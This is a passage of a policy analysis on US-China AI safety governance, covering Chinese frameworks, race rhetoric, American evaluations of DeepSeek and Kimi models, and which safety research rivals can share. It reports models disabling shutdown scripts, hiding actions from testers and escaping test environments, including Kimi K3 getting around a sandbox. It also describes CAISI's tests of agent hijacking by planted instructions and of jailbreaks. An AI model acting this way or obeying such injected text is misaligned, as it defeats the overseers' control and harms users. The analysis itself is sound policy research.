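The second version also warned that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and told developers to leave sensitive material on these subjects out of their training data. It contained the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models. A flaw in an open-weight model can spread to every product built on it, and criminals can retrain the model for their own purposes. TC260 proposed only better assessment to address the spread of flaws, and Sheehan and Singer find this unsatisfying.

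By September 2026, TC260 was citing reports that models had already disabled shutdown scripts, hidden their actions from testers, or broken out of test environments into real systems. Version 3.0 also warns that AI is starting to improve itself, perhaps faster than people can foresee or control, and urges work on common rules for catastrophic risks. But it makes innovation and development the first priority, and calls for regulators to give companies room for mistakes by letting them try new products under supervision.

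Sheehan and Singer concluded that version 2.0 was mainly for readers in China, although the frameworks could be seen as diplomacy because they are guidance and TC260 also publishes them in English. The CAC released version 2.0 at a domestic cybersecurity event instead of waiting a week for the United Nations General Assembly. TC260 had drafted a plan for detailed standards four months after the first version, and ten days after the second it invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks. This is good evidence that Chinese officials use the frameworks, but weaker evidence that they put loss of control near the top of a list of nearly 30 risks.

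### From guidance to rules in 2026

The policy on AI agents that three Chinese agencies issued in May 2026 has more force. It lists "operational loss of control" as a risk and, CNA reports, requires developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. Under the policy, users should know which decisions an agent makes by itself and keep the final say. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, says would be the first in the world. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of reports by Bloomberg and others, describes plans for much broader standards and for legislation, but the reports give no timetable.

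On 16 October, two ministries proposed Chinese export controls on AI. According to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, the draft would ban exporting AI with powerful cyber abilities, such as escaping from a sandbox (a sealed test environment) or copying itself, unless the AI was already public. Companies would need a licence to export a frontier model if, for example, it had at least two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or its training had used at least 10²⁶ calculations.

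The purpose of these thresholds is unclear, though they look like safety rules. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) points out that Beijing has mostly used this list of controlled technologies to gain leverage over other countries, as with rare earths. Banning a model's export also does little to protect people in China from it. Companies already have to register exports of the listed technologies, so the ministries will at least learn what is leaving the country before they finalize the rules.

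### Scientists and the institutions they advise

Chinese scientists worried about catastrophic risks from AI before the government did. Wen Gao runs a major AI laboratory and has lectured the party's Politburo on AI. In a 2021 paper, he and his co-authors argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, could far surpass human abilities if it were able to improve itself. They argued that the results would be catastrophic unless people prepared countermeasures. In 2023 Andrew Yao, probably China's most respected computer scientist, and Lan Xue, who chaired the committee behind the 2021 principles, joined Western colleagues in urging large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

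Sheehan notes that senior academics often have more influence on policy in China than in the United States, where company executives dominate the debate. China's senior academics do not all agree. At a conference in Shanghai in 2024, Gao called AGI a distant possibility, while Yao and Zhou Bowen, the director of the state-affiliated Shanghai AI Lab, wanted research to shift urgently towards safety.

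People who advise the government may also worry more about other risks. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan describes asking roughly a dozen Chinese AI policy experts to rank risks over the coming decade. In early 2024, the effect on jobs came sixth out of seven. In early 2026, it came second, just behind misinformation and far ahead of everything else, including catastrophic risk. Sheehan calls these surveys very unscientific, but official documents changed in the same direction.

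The China AI Safety and Development Association came out of this community. In 2024, several parts of the Chinese state were competing to lead on AI, and Sheehan expected this to make it hard to create a new safety institute. In February 2025, leading institutions launched the association alongside the AI summit in Paris. Singer and Sheehan find its claim to strong government support credible. Bringing existing institutes into a network was probably easier than deciding which ministry should own a new one.

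Zhou also chairs a standards group whose vice-chairs come from bodies including China's cyber emergency centre and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. At the group's first meeting, in March 2026, he called for anticipating frontier risks and exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's test results, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. A group like this could turn a method that scientists agreed on into a Chinese standard.

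### What companies promise and what they publish

Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, was the first Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which companies from several countries voluntarily pledged in Seoul in May 2024 to put safeguards on powerful models. Around the time DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, sixteen companies announced similar voluntary commitments within China.

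It is hard to tell how well Chinese companies are keeping their safety commitments. Sheehan found in 2024 that most Chinese research on the safety of advanced AI came from universities and that the leading companies published relatively little, unlike their American counterparts. In 2025, he and Singer still judged that China's system for evaluating frontier risks lagged behind America's. Much of what foreigners know about dangerous capabilities in Chinese models comes from outside testers such as the American and British institutes. In August 2026, for example, Kimi K3 got around the sandbox in which UK AISI was testing it, according to CNA.

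Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter offers another outside check. In May 2026 the group reported that frontier models' safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. In August it reported that several models had crossed a key risk threshold. Between September and late October the newsletter also reported that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in stages, ByteDance had set up a new safety department and Moonshot was curbing Kimi's use in cyber attacks.

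These steps are useful, but a staged release does not show outsiders what the developer tested or what result would have stopped the release. Publishing the methods and general results would show them, but a company that admitted its model was dangerous might attract attention from both its own regulators and foreign governments. Singer and Sheehan expect Chinese companies to become more hesitant to depart from the party's unwritten norms on safety as the party watches them more closely.

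### Whether Beijing is racing to AGI

American companies and officials often say the United States is racing China to AGI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that China's published plans do not support this claim. In August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the AI+ plan for spreading AI through six broad areas, including science and government. *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy* (Singer, 2025) reports that the plan aims for AI applications to reach 90% of large parts of the economy by 2030. The plan calls for assessments of the risk to jobs but never mentions AGI.

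The 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026 refers cautiously to exploring ways to develop "general artificial intelligence". The Chinese term is closer to "general-purpose AI" and suggests wide usefulness more than a machine that matches the human mind. The plan also directs officials to deal with AI's effects on employment. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which many countries could use at once.

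Spending and organisation also suggest that China is not making a state-led push for AGI. Transformer notes that Beijing has not pooled the country's computing power, which such a push would need. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because a giant like Alibaba can pay for AI research out of its other businesses. Singer found that venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell to $4.7 billion in the second quarter of 2025, the lowest in a decade.

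There is also evidence for a race. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Alibaba has promised models with five to ten trillion parameters, according to Colville. Since 2017 the government has aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030, and it backs that aim with state investment funds and subsidies. After DeepSeek released R1, provincial officials reportedly began screening the company's investors, and some of its staff handed in their passports because they knew things that might count as state secrets. These measures suggest that the government sees AI as more than an ordinary industry.

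All this suggests that Beijing wants to use AI throughout its economy and keep up with the United States, but there is no good public evidence that it is racing to reach AGI. Published plans cannot rule out a secret programme, and the leadership could change its mind if it believed that AGI was close and that whoever built it first would dominate. If Beijing cares mostly about adoption, it should be less tempted to take risks than the states in the race models. But a Chinese company trying to match the best American model may take many of the same risks whatever its government wants.

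### Containment, access and political control

Many people in Beijing suspect that American talk of AI safety is a way to hold China back, but Chinese officials can distrust foreigners who warn of a risk and still believe the risk is real. When American AI executives called for slower development in September 2026, the state newspaper China Daily described it as a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance. On the same day, TC260 published version 3.0 of its framework, which warned of several of the dangers the executives had named.

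They have some reason for this distrust. Transformer describes how concern about AGI helped shape the American chip controls of October 2022, which aimed to slow China's progress. In 2024 Dario Amodei, one of the executives who later called for slower development, described a strategy for allied democracies to scale up AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to key chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has written that "the real threat to AI safety" is letting any other nation set the global standard. An American may sincerely want both to make AI safer and to slow China down, but in Beijing the concern for safety can look like a cover for slowing China.

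The suspicion also harms people in China who want stricter rules. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a participant complained that the new US AI Action Plan, which opens by describing a race for global dominance, made it very hard for those in China who were arguing for guardrails. But the complaint is also convenient for Beijing, which can use it against any limit it would rather avoid. Chinese officials also warn about foreign models. In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI cyber model could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure.

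Beijing also demands fairness in AI governance. The Global AI Governance Initiative calls for developing countries to have a greater voice and opposes attempts to keep others from developing AI. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) quotes a Foreign Ministry spokesman calling AI an asset shared by all humanity and saying the United Nations should play the main role. Beijing has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. The demand for fairness helps Chinese companies looking for customers abroad, but it also gives poorer countries a reason to join a safety agreement, since few would accept limits on AI without some access to its benefits. China's draft export controls could make this position harder to defend, because they would require licences for its strongest models too.

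Western critics reply that what Beijing calls safety is partly political control. OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in the argument, has told the Trump administration that American AI should prevail over "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI". Sheehan and Singer are more careful, but they also find that control over politically sensitive content has been the main force behind China's binding rules. They see Chinese fears of losing control of AI as partly a concern for the party's control, as well as humanity's.

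The criticism is right about most of the binding rules but applies much less to the recent work on agents and weapons. A tester can measure whether a model helps someone make a pathogen without testing what it says about Taiwan. But Chinese regulators use the word *anquan* for both kinds of test, so an American agency that recognised all of China's *anquan* tests as safety tests would also be approving political censorship.

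## How the wording of safety proposals affects the rivalry

Officials in Beijing and Washington often know each other's AI safety proposals only from the published text. The wording could affect the rivalry in four steps. First, someone proposes a safety measure and names a threat to justify it. Officials in the other country then decide whether the proposal targets dangerous AI or their country. That makes it easier or harder for people there who want stricter safety rules to win arguments at home. Finally, their government changes its policy, and officials in the first country interpret the change.

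ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026) reports that in September 2026, after Dario Amodei called for slower AI development, Global Times, a newspaper under the Communist Party's People's Daily, accused him of hiding an agenda against China behind concern for global safety. The editorial attributed three measures to this agenda: a ban on selling powerful chips and chip-making machines to China, action against distillation, and tighter security to stop the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It claimed that Amodei wanted to strangle Chinese AI first and negotiate a slowdown afterwards.

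The later steps are harder to see. TC260 kept warning about loss of control that same month, so the hostile reception of Amodei's essay did not stop official work on the danger he had described. The effect of words is also hard to separate from the effect of policies. Global Times disliked both Amodei's remark that democracies must not be naive about China and the three measures, and a ban on chip sales would still block those sales however politely it was worded.

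### Race language from 2017 to 2026

American talk of an AI race with China began in 2017, according to Transformer, after Beijing announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that if it restricted American work on technologies such as facial recognition, Chinese companies would get ahead. The defence contractors Palantir and Scale AI used the same fear to argue for more military spending on AI. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

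People who feared powerful AI also began to talk about a race. Many of them expected AGI soon and thought whoever built it first might gain a lasting advantage. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and called for a trillion-dollar programme of computing and energy projects to beat China. Later that year, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed a strategy for allied democracies that he called an "entente" and credited to a draft from the think tank RAND. Under this strategy, authoritarian countries could become liberal democracies and share in the economic benefits of AI, or face a military that AI had made superior to their own.

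A Chinese official could reasonably read the entente as a plan to end Communist Party rule. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) warn against giving that impression. They think China's leaders might do anything from cutting corners on safety to going to war if they saw American AI as a threat to their power at home.

Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, recalls that leading developers used to present AI as a benefit to all humanity, with some risks to manage, but by 2024 increasingly presented it as a contest that China might win. Scholars call this securitisation, which means presenting an issue as a threat to a group's existence. If the audience agrees, it will accept measures that were hard to justify before. Rendall and colleagues report that in the same year, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan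 Project to build AGI.

Opponents of regulation also cited the race with China. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which Transformer describes as the first US proposal to require companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, which warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill, though it is hard to tell how much this argument contributed. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, David Sacks took it as proof that President Trump had been right to cancel Joe Biden's executive order on AI. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on Trump's AI Action Plan, including to argue for looser copyright rules for training data.

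Abiri calls the argument behind these campaigns the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that developing AI faster always improves national security more than oversight could. The argument does not always succeed. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation warned that America would otherwise lose to China. The House of Representatives passed the ban in May 2025, but it never became law.

The pattern continued in 2026. Mediafax's *Kimi K3, noul model AI al chinezilor, zguduie piața* reports that after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, David Sacks complained that American politicians were banning data centres, adding state rules and pressing for federal agencies that could license the most advanced models. Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China’s burgeoning AI efforts* cites a Bloomberg columnist who thought China's progress could be a "gift" to American AI companies because it strengthened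 their case against regulation. In September Trump rejected calls for a slowdown, saying America had to keep its lead, and Scott Bessent warned that nothing else would matter if Beijing moved ahead.

The idea of a race is easier to use against safety rules than for them. Aschenbrenner had to persuade readers that the United States should win a lead over China and then give up part of it for safety work, while a company that opposes a safety law only has to argue for winning the lead.

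### How strong the evidence for an effect is

The most direct evidence that American wording weakens safety advocates in China is a complaint in Shanghai that the AI Action Plan had made it very hard to argue for guardrails. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, was there for the World AI Conference when the plan came out in July 2025, and Transformer reports her account. However, the complaint is a single remark by an unnamed person, and it does not identify any Chinese rule that the plan delayed or weakened. Chinese officials continued drafting rules against loss of control afterwards. Some of the plan's policies might also have worried people in Beijing however they were worded, since the plan aimed to remove regulatory barriers and spread American technology around the world.

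Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance, calls the story of a race for decisive advantage "the most dangerous fiction". Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He fears that the story could become true, because Chinese leaders who thought America was racing for permanent dominance would have a reason to race too.

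Americans have clearly promoted the story, and China's published plans do not describe a race to superintelligence, but the claim about Beijing's reaction is still a prediction. Transformer's article isn't independent confirmation, because it draws on a paper that the article's author and editor wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh. Ó hÉigeartaigh's word "fiction" applies only to a race for superintelligence and lasting dominance. The two countries do compete over chips, models and customers.

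Werner describes a feedback loop in which American talk of a winner-takes-all contest pushes China to speed up, and China's response then seems to prove the Americans right. She mentions Chinese restrictions on exports of gallium and germanium, two materials used in chip-making, and a $47.5 billion Chinese investment fund for chips. Both followed American chip controls, so they are better evidence of how China responds to those controls than to American rhetoric.

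Researchers could test the effect of describing AI development as a race by showing people in both countries the same safety proposal, adding that description for a randomly chosen group, and comparing the answers. No published study seems to have done this. The nearest evidence is *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in several countries that asked people what kind of AI regulation they preferred. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain favoured international rules over national ones. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference.

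In the same survey, people who saw AI as riskier gave safety more weight relative to innovation. Support for international rules was stronger among people who already favoured solving global problems together, even if that meant giving up some national sovereignty. These are correlations, but if they reflect causes, a frightening description of AI could increase support for safety rules at home without making an agreement with China more popular. The survey covered ordinary citizens, whereas officials and their advisers decide how to respond to a foreign proposal.

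It is easier to document how race language makes cooperation politically riskier in the United States. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called for more international cooperation on AI at a Capitol Hill panel with two Chinese scientists. Transformer reports that conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Doug Kelly, who runs the Meta-funded advocacy group American Edge Project, claimed that politicians like Sanders were "walking right into" a Chinese propaganda campaign. The Trump administration still agreed to an official AI dialogue with Beijing that year.

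### American evaluations of DeepSeek and Kimi

CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models make a good case study because the tests stayed broadly similar from 2025 to 2026 while their presentation changed. In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

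The security results were worse for DeepSeek. CAISI tested whether an attacker could hijack an AI agent by planting malicious instructions in the material it was working on. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than the American agents to follow such instructions, and some sent phishing emails or stole passwords in the simulation. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request so that a model ignores its safety training, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

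Any company using DeepSeek would want to know these safety findings. But the announcement put them beside commercial findings that DeepSeek lagged in cost and adoption, and opened with Howard Lutnick's boast that "American AI dominates". South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) gave readers in Hong Kong the results along with the report's description of Chinese models as "adversary AI".

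CAISI also accused DeepSeek's models of repeating four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Language made a large difference in a test of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking that CAISI published in December 2025. The model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when it answered in Chinese but only 7% in English.

Later tests by others gave mixed results. Ozerov (2026) asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of politically sensitive questions for the testing company Vals AI, and reports in *How pro-China are Chinese models?* that some Chinese models would criticise their government. GLM-5.3 Flash, for example, answered "yes" when asked whether China violates human rights. According to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, the American company CTGT trained a new model on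 answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash. The DeepSeek model had claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, but the new model acknowledged the evidence. This was one experiment by a company that sells customised models. Semafor also reports that nobody has produced solid evidence that Chinese models contain hidden backdoors for stealing users' data, which is another American fear.

CAISI's tone was plainer in 2026. Its May report on DeepSeek V4 Pro included no statement from Lutnick and did not use the word "adversary". CAISI also found that DeepSeek was cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, whereas its 2025 cost comparison had favoured an American model. A testing body is easier to believe when it publishes results that favour each country's models.

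The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 in July 2026 focused most closely on the hazard. UK AISI and CAISI asked each model to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had initial access.

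The testers also stated the limits of their test openly. The simulated network had no defenders, and the estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability relied on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. They had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, so the results did not show whose safeguards worked better.

A tester can explain most of this danger without mentioning China. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes it as a problem with open weights. A company can monitor users and ban attackers only while it keeps control of its model. The same warning would apply to an American open-weight model, and a Chinese regulator could repeat it without singling out Chinese companies.

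China's government does not seem to have answered the CAISI reports directly. It has been quicker to respond when Washington took or threatened action against Chinese companies. In March 2025, after bureaus of the US Commerce Department reportedly banned DeepSeek from government devices, a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman objected to overstretching the concept of national security (Zhou, *China opposes politicizing trade and tech issues*, 2025). A spokesman had made the same complaint a month earlier when a reporter asked about the attention DeepSeek was getting (MLex, *China opposes ideological divisions, national security overreach on DeepSeek*, 2025).

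Beijing's language grew sharper in July 2026, when American officials called for investigations and possible sanctions over distillation. Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes a Commerce Ministry spokesperson who called the threats a form of "AI hegemony". In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the statement's American translators point out that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that distillation was common in both countries. The ministry answered the US security agencies' statement of 8 September in only a day, according to *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026).

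This pattern suggests that Beijing minds bans and sanctions more than unflattering test results. The evidence is weak because spokespeople mostly answer the questions reporters ask. But if Beijing does mind bans and sanctions more, the greatest risk of a hostile label like "adversary AI" may be that it helps justify a ban.

### The case for competitive wording

People who want more safety work in Washington have good reasons to mention China. Samm Sacks says, "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." Werner opposes describing AI development as a race but concedes that presenting AI as an existential competition with China is essentially the only effective way left to win bipartisan support for government spending. She thinks even climate measures became possible only when supporters tied them to China.

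The AI Action Plan opens with a line about global dominance, but it also directs CAISI to evaluate advanced Chinese models and publish the results. A safety advocate could reasonably prefer a sound evaluation, even one announced in an unfriendly press release, to no evaluation.

Brundage and Werner use a different kind of competitive argument to urge Trump to strike an AI deal with China. They argue, in terms he might like, that a deal could secure his reputation as a peacemaker and that American leadership on safety could make American products more attractive abroad. They also think that an administration less interested in spreading liberal values may find it easier to bargain with Beijing over a single shared danger. They quote Trump's January 2025 remark that AI could become "the rabbit that gets away" as evidence that he might listen.

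This appeal to national interest is safer than the entente, because America would gain from being more careful without China having to lose. Brundage and Werner want Washington to keep competing but also to reassure Beijing that it does not intend to undermine the Communist Party's authority. An adviser could make their argument in the White House, and it would do little harm if a Chinese official later read it.

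The rivalry is also real, and a proposal that ignored it would look naive. The Los Angeles Times article *Chinese AI model rivals ChatGPT, jolting Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 came first in one ranking of models that write code for websites, at half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In February, Anthropic had accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using distillation to copy Claude's abilities. Chinese state media also describe AI as a contest. The Global Times article *Western vilification won’t slow growth of China’s AI* (2026) claims that Chinese companies are breaking a Western-dominated market order.

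Friendly wording doesn't prove friendly aims. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi Jinping said AI should be a "symphony" of global cooperation, just after Moonshot released Kimi K3. The Los Angeles Times wrote that the timing was unlikely to be a coincidence.

The strongest objection to gentler wording is that Beijing may call American proposals containment however they are worded. ABC Color observes that China's government answers criticism of its military spending in much the same way, by insisting that its rise threatens nobody and accusing Washington of trying to hold it back. If Beijing would respond this way regardless of phrasing, careful wording loses support in Washington and gains nothing in Beijing.

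That is probably true of state newspapers. But Chinese scientists and standards experts also read American texts, and they may want to use a test method from abroad. It is awkward for them to recommend a method to their own regulators if it was published as a defence against "adversary AI". They could more easily recommend one that explains how an open-weight model can help an attacker, even if the wording did not win over Global Times.

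### Three proposals, reworded

The reworded versions below describe the danger both countries share. They contain the same requests for each country and no claim of advantage for either. The original wording comes from CAISI's description of its task, Brundage and Werner's article, and Aschenbrenner's essay as Rendall and colleagues quote it.

| Subject | Original | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | CAISI assesses "the capabilities of U.S. and adversary AI systems" and foreign influence through "adversaries' AI systems". | Powerful AI from any country can help attackers or obey them. Each government should test the most capable models in use, whoever made them, for these dangers, and publish its methods. |
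| Repairing software | Brundage and Werner want Washington to pay for "patching vulnerabilities in open source code at scale", partly so that allies prefer American to Chinese leadership in AI. | Weak points in shared software expose hospitals and power companies everywhere to AI-aided attacks. Both governments should pay to find and repair them. |
| Time for safety work | Aschenbrenner argues that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because America could give up part of it "to get safety right". | Nobody yet knows how to control AI that rapidly improves itself. Developers in both countries should stop at the same warning signs and finish agreed safety work before they continue. |

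Under the new wording for testing, CAISI's reports would keep most of their findings, including DeepSeek's weakness against hijacking and Kimi K3's ability to attack a network. They would lose the ongoing comparison of the two countries, which American officials want when they set policy on chips, and the search for foreign influence. A government has good reason to look harder at software from a country whose spies it fears, and China's state security minister has warned about American models for much the same reason. CAISI could move the comparison and the search to separate reports, but it might then find it harder to defend its budget, since the administration gives it work partly because of competition with China.

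The software proposal would lose the least from rewording. Brundage and Werner already describe the repairs as being in the global interest, so only the remark about allies has to go, though that remark may be what persuades a member of Congress to vote for the money. The plan could also fail if it asks China to do the same and Washington waits for Beijing to agree. Repairing an American hospital's software makes the hospital safer whether or not China agrees, so the United States should start now and invite China to match it.

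The rewording of Aschenbrenner's proposal changes the policy as well as the tone. He wants the United States to be able to use its lead to slow down without China's agreement. Under the reworded version, it would depend on China to stop at the same point, and if China refused or cheated, the United States could lose its lead by pausing. The new version also omits one of his main reasons for wanting the lead, his fear of permanent totalitarian rule. A reader who shares that fear would think it left out the greater danger.

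## Which safety research can be shared with a rival

Even a neutrally worded project can help a rival build better AI or reveal secrets. The United States faced a similar problem in the early 1960s, when it shared the basic design of permissive action links, which are locks that prevent unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons, with the Soviet Union. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both countries wanted to prevent accidental escalation, and that the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. AI safety techniques are often harder to separate from the technology they protect.

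### Four risks of working with a rival

Bucknall and colleagues describe four risks of joint safety research. It could advance AI everywhere, including dangerous abilities that one side would rather have to itself. It could also help the rival more than one's own side, which mainly worries whoever is ahead. Joint work could expose secrets about things other than AI. For example, researchers estimating the damage from an AI-aided cyber attack may need to know the weak points of a country's computer networks. Finally, a partner could use the project to do harm, perhaps by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in shared software.

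They assessed four areas of research for these risks. Verification means methods for checking claims about AI, such as how much computing power a developer used. Protocols are agreed procedures, such as rules for reporting incidents. Infrastructure means shared software and computers. Evaluations are tests of what AI can do and how safe it is.

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes secrets | Opens a way to do harm |
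|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal: it checks claims about a system and mostly doesn't improve it | Minimal: the partners can limit checks to properties they all know about | Minimal to moderate: work on checks built into chips may reveal hardware details | Minimal to moderate: a partner could hide a backdoor that lets it fake compliance |
| Protocols | Minimal: they write down existing knowledge | Minimal: they can keep to what everyone already knows | Minimal: the partners can leave out sensitive subjects | Minimal: nobody handles an AI system, though some states have bent standards to their own interests |
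| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate: general tools also help people build AI | Minimal to moderate: the rival could use the tools too, but its partners might notice | Moderate: new systems may build on national ones and reveal their details | Moderate: a partner could misuse shared computers or plant a backdoor |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate: ways of getting the most out of a model may spread, but they add little to what developers already do | Minimal to moderate: the rival may learn those methods | Moderate: tests for weapons or cyber abilities need specialist knowledge | Minimal to moderate: joint testing may give a partner access to a model, though misuse would be hard to hide |

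Bucknall and colleagues rate protocols as the safest area, followed by verification, but do not rule out work in the other two. The ratings are their judgements, not measurements, and each covers very different projects. For example, testing for cyber attacks may require many military secrets, while testing for biased answers requires none. Sharing a program that runs tests, like the British institute's Inspect, reveals little, but a shared computing centre could also be used to train a weapon. A government should therefore rate individual projects and use the table mainly to see what to look for.

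Careful design can also lower a risk rating. The Open Skies Treaty lets member countries fly over one another's territory to observe it, but only with certified sensors whose resolution the members agreed on in advance. Partners in AI verification could similarly agree on what a check will reveal before they build it. To guard against backdoors, Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools publicly and rewarding anyone who finds a flaw.

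*Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) adds a risk that the table mostly misses. People can reveal how advanced their country's AI is without explaining how to build it. If a developer mentions that it has begun testing for a dangerous ability, listeners may infer that its models are close to having it. Even an unusual interest in biological weapons could be a clue. A rival could use such clues to find weaknesses or plan around a strength. Guest and Williams are less sure that these leaks make a race worse, because race models disagree about what happens when rivals know more about each other.

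### When safety research makes AI more capable

A capability externality is a side effect of safety research that makes AI systems more capable. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's opinions of its answers.

First, people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. Developers then use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to give each answer a score *r*. The reward model should score answers so that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ is the same S-shaped function that CAISI uses for its ability scores. If A scores two points higher than B, people should prefer it about 88% of the time. Finally, developers train the original model to give answers that score highly.

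Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give the kinds of answers that human raters prefer. If raters prefer a refusal to a recipe for poison, the model learns to refuse. But they also prefer clear answers that do what the user asked, so the same training makes the model more useful, including to an army. The method works for whatever values the raters hold. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) points out that a developer can use it to teach a model to respect freedom and equality, or to follow Communist Party ideology. RLHF is no longer worth hiding, since researchers published it years ago and developers in both countries use it. It would be harder to decide whether to share a new method that also made models both safer and more useful.

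Interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, has in a few cases inspired more efficient model designs, according to RAND. These designs are no safer than the old ones, but they help developers who are short of computing power, including Chinese developers affected by export controls.

Guest and Williams list three kinds of technical research that should add little to capabilities:

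- **Multi-agent safety** keeps AI systems safe when they interact. In the "flash crash" of 2010, interactions between fairly simple trading programs caused real losses on financial markets. Neither country can solve this problem alone, because its systems will meet the other's.
- **Power aversion** discourages AI from gathering money or influence that it does not need for its task. This may even make a system less capable.
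- **Anomaly detection** warns operators when a system behaves strangely or receives an input very unlike its training data.

Filters that block requests for dangerous help are a candidate for sharing because they add little to a model's abilities. But a government could also use them to censor political questions, so a funder should ask what a partner would want to filter.

Most safety techniques have some effect on capability. Sheehan suggests weighing how much a technique improves safety against how much it improves capability. If a technique made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, he writes, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to use it. The numbers are only an illustration, and nobody has a common scale for safety and capability. But the principle is sensible, because if developers in both countries adopted the technique, both would get the 2% and the gap between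 them would hardly change.

A bigger worry is what developers would do with the extra 25%. RAND warns that better "seatbelts and brakes" might help Chinese organisations move faster and take more risks. For example, an army might trust somewhat safer AI with a task that the AI still could not do reliably. American officials declined to share nuclear locks with Pakistan partly because they feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons closer to launch if it had better control over them.

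Sharing could therefore backfire through the risk compensation that Stafford and colleagues describe, which can also occur in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is also 0.2. The leader can maintain full safety, because a follower that cut its safety level to 0.8 to overtake would have an 80% chance of winning safely, which is no better for it than staying behind. Now suppose that both adopt a technique that removes a quarter of the risk at every safety level without slowing either of them down. This raises the follower's chance of winning safely at a safety level of 0.8 to 85%, so it would take the gamble. To prevent this, the leader has to lower its own safety level to 0.67, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 25%.

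| Enmity *e* | Chance of disaster without the technique | Chance of disaster with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 25% |

Sharing the technique helps when enmity is high because the leader's safety level is already so low that the follower could not overtake even with no precautions. The leader has no need to go lower, so the whole improvement remains. With less enmity, both sides still have precautions to give up, and doing so can offset the improvement. Real developers probably don't adjust their precautions this precisely. The problem would also disappear if both sides promised to keep their existing precautions and did so.

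### Safety in parallel and more cautious proposals

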